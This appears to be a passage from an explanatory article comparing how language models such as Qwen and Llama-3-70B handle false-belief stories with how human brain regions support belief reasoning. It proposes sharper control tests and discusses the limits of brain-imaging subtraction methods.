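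In one plot used by Sahin and colleagues, Alice tells Jennifer by phone that she has dyed her hair violet. Qwen got at most 16 of 225 true-belief prompts wrong in one test, so it answered at least 59 of the 75 about Jennifer correctly. But the mechanism doesn't explain why davinci-003 failed Ullman's phone-call story, and other accounts also predict trouble with unstated inferences.

Asking about Mark would be a sharper test. If the signal encodes that somebody's belief is outdated but not whose, the model should say that Mark, like John, will look for the cat in its old location. If the signal is tied to a character, as the labels in Llama-3-70B are, the model should answer correctly about Mark. Sahin and colleagues say they have not yet tested this, because their stories offered only two possible answers and asked about only one person's belief.

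None of these studies looked inside a model while it was failing one of Ullman's stories. Researchers could also write versions of the stories that don't involve anyone's beliefs. An automatic message could replace the phone call, correcting an online inventory after someone moves an item. A model that fails both versions has trouble updating records in general, while one that fails only the phone call version has trouble tracking what people believe.

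### Whether people also rely on general mechanisms

People need working memory, attention and self-control to pass a false-belief test. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) attributes these functions to the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions separate from those that respond to other people's mental states. Three-year-olds' failures on the photograph task also suggest that part of the difficulty is not specific to reasoning about mental states.

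Brain imaging may make human reasoning about beliefs look more specialised than it is. When researchers subtract the brain activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs, they remove whatever the two tasks share. Sahin and colleagues were looking for that shared part in Qwen. Some of the contrast between a specialised brain and a general-purpose model could therefore come from the difference in methods.

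Researchers can also use the subtraction method to find some specialisation in an artificial network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that some units in a network designed to be organised like a brain respond more to false-belief questions. The effect was weak, at 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for units that responded more to arithmetic.

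The human right temporoparietal junction and Qwen's mismatch heads do seem to represent different things. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the human region reflects what a person believes but not whether the belief is true. Qwen's mismatch heads respond to whether a record is outdated and much less to what the answer is, so they are unlikely to be a counterpart of that region. They could still resemble the general part of human belief reasoning, which the subtraction leaves out.
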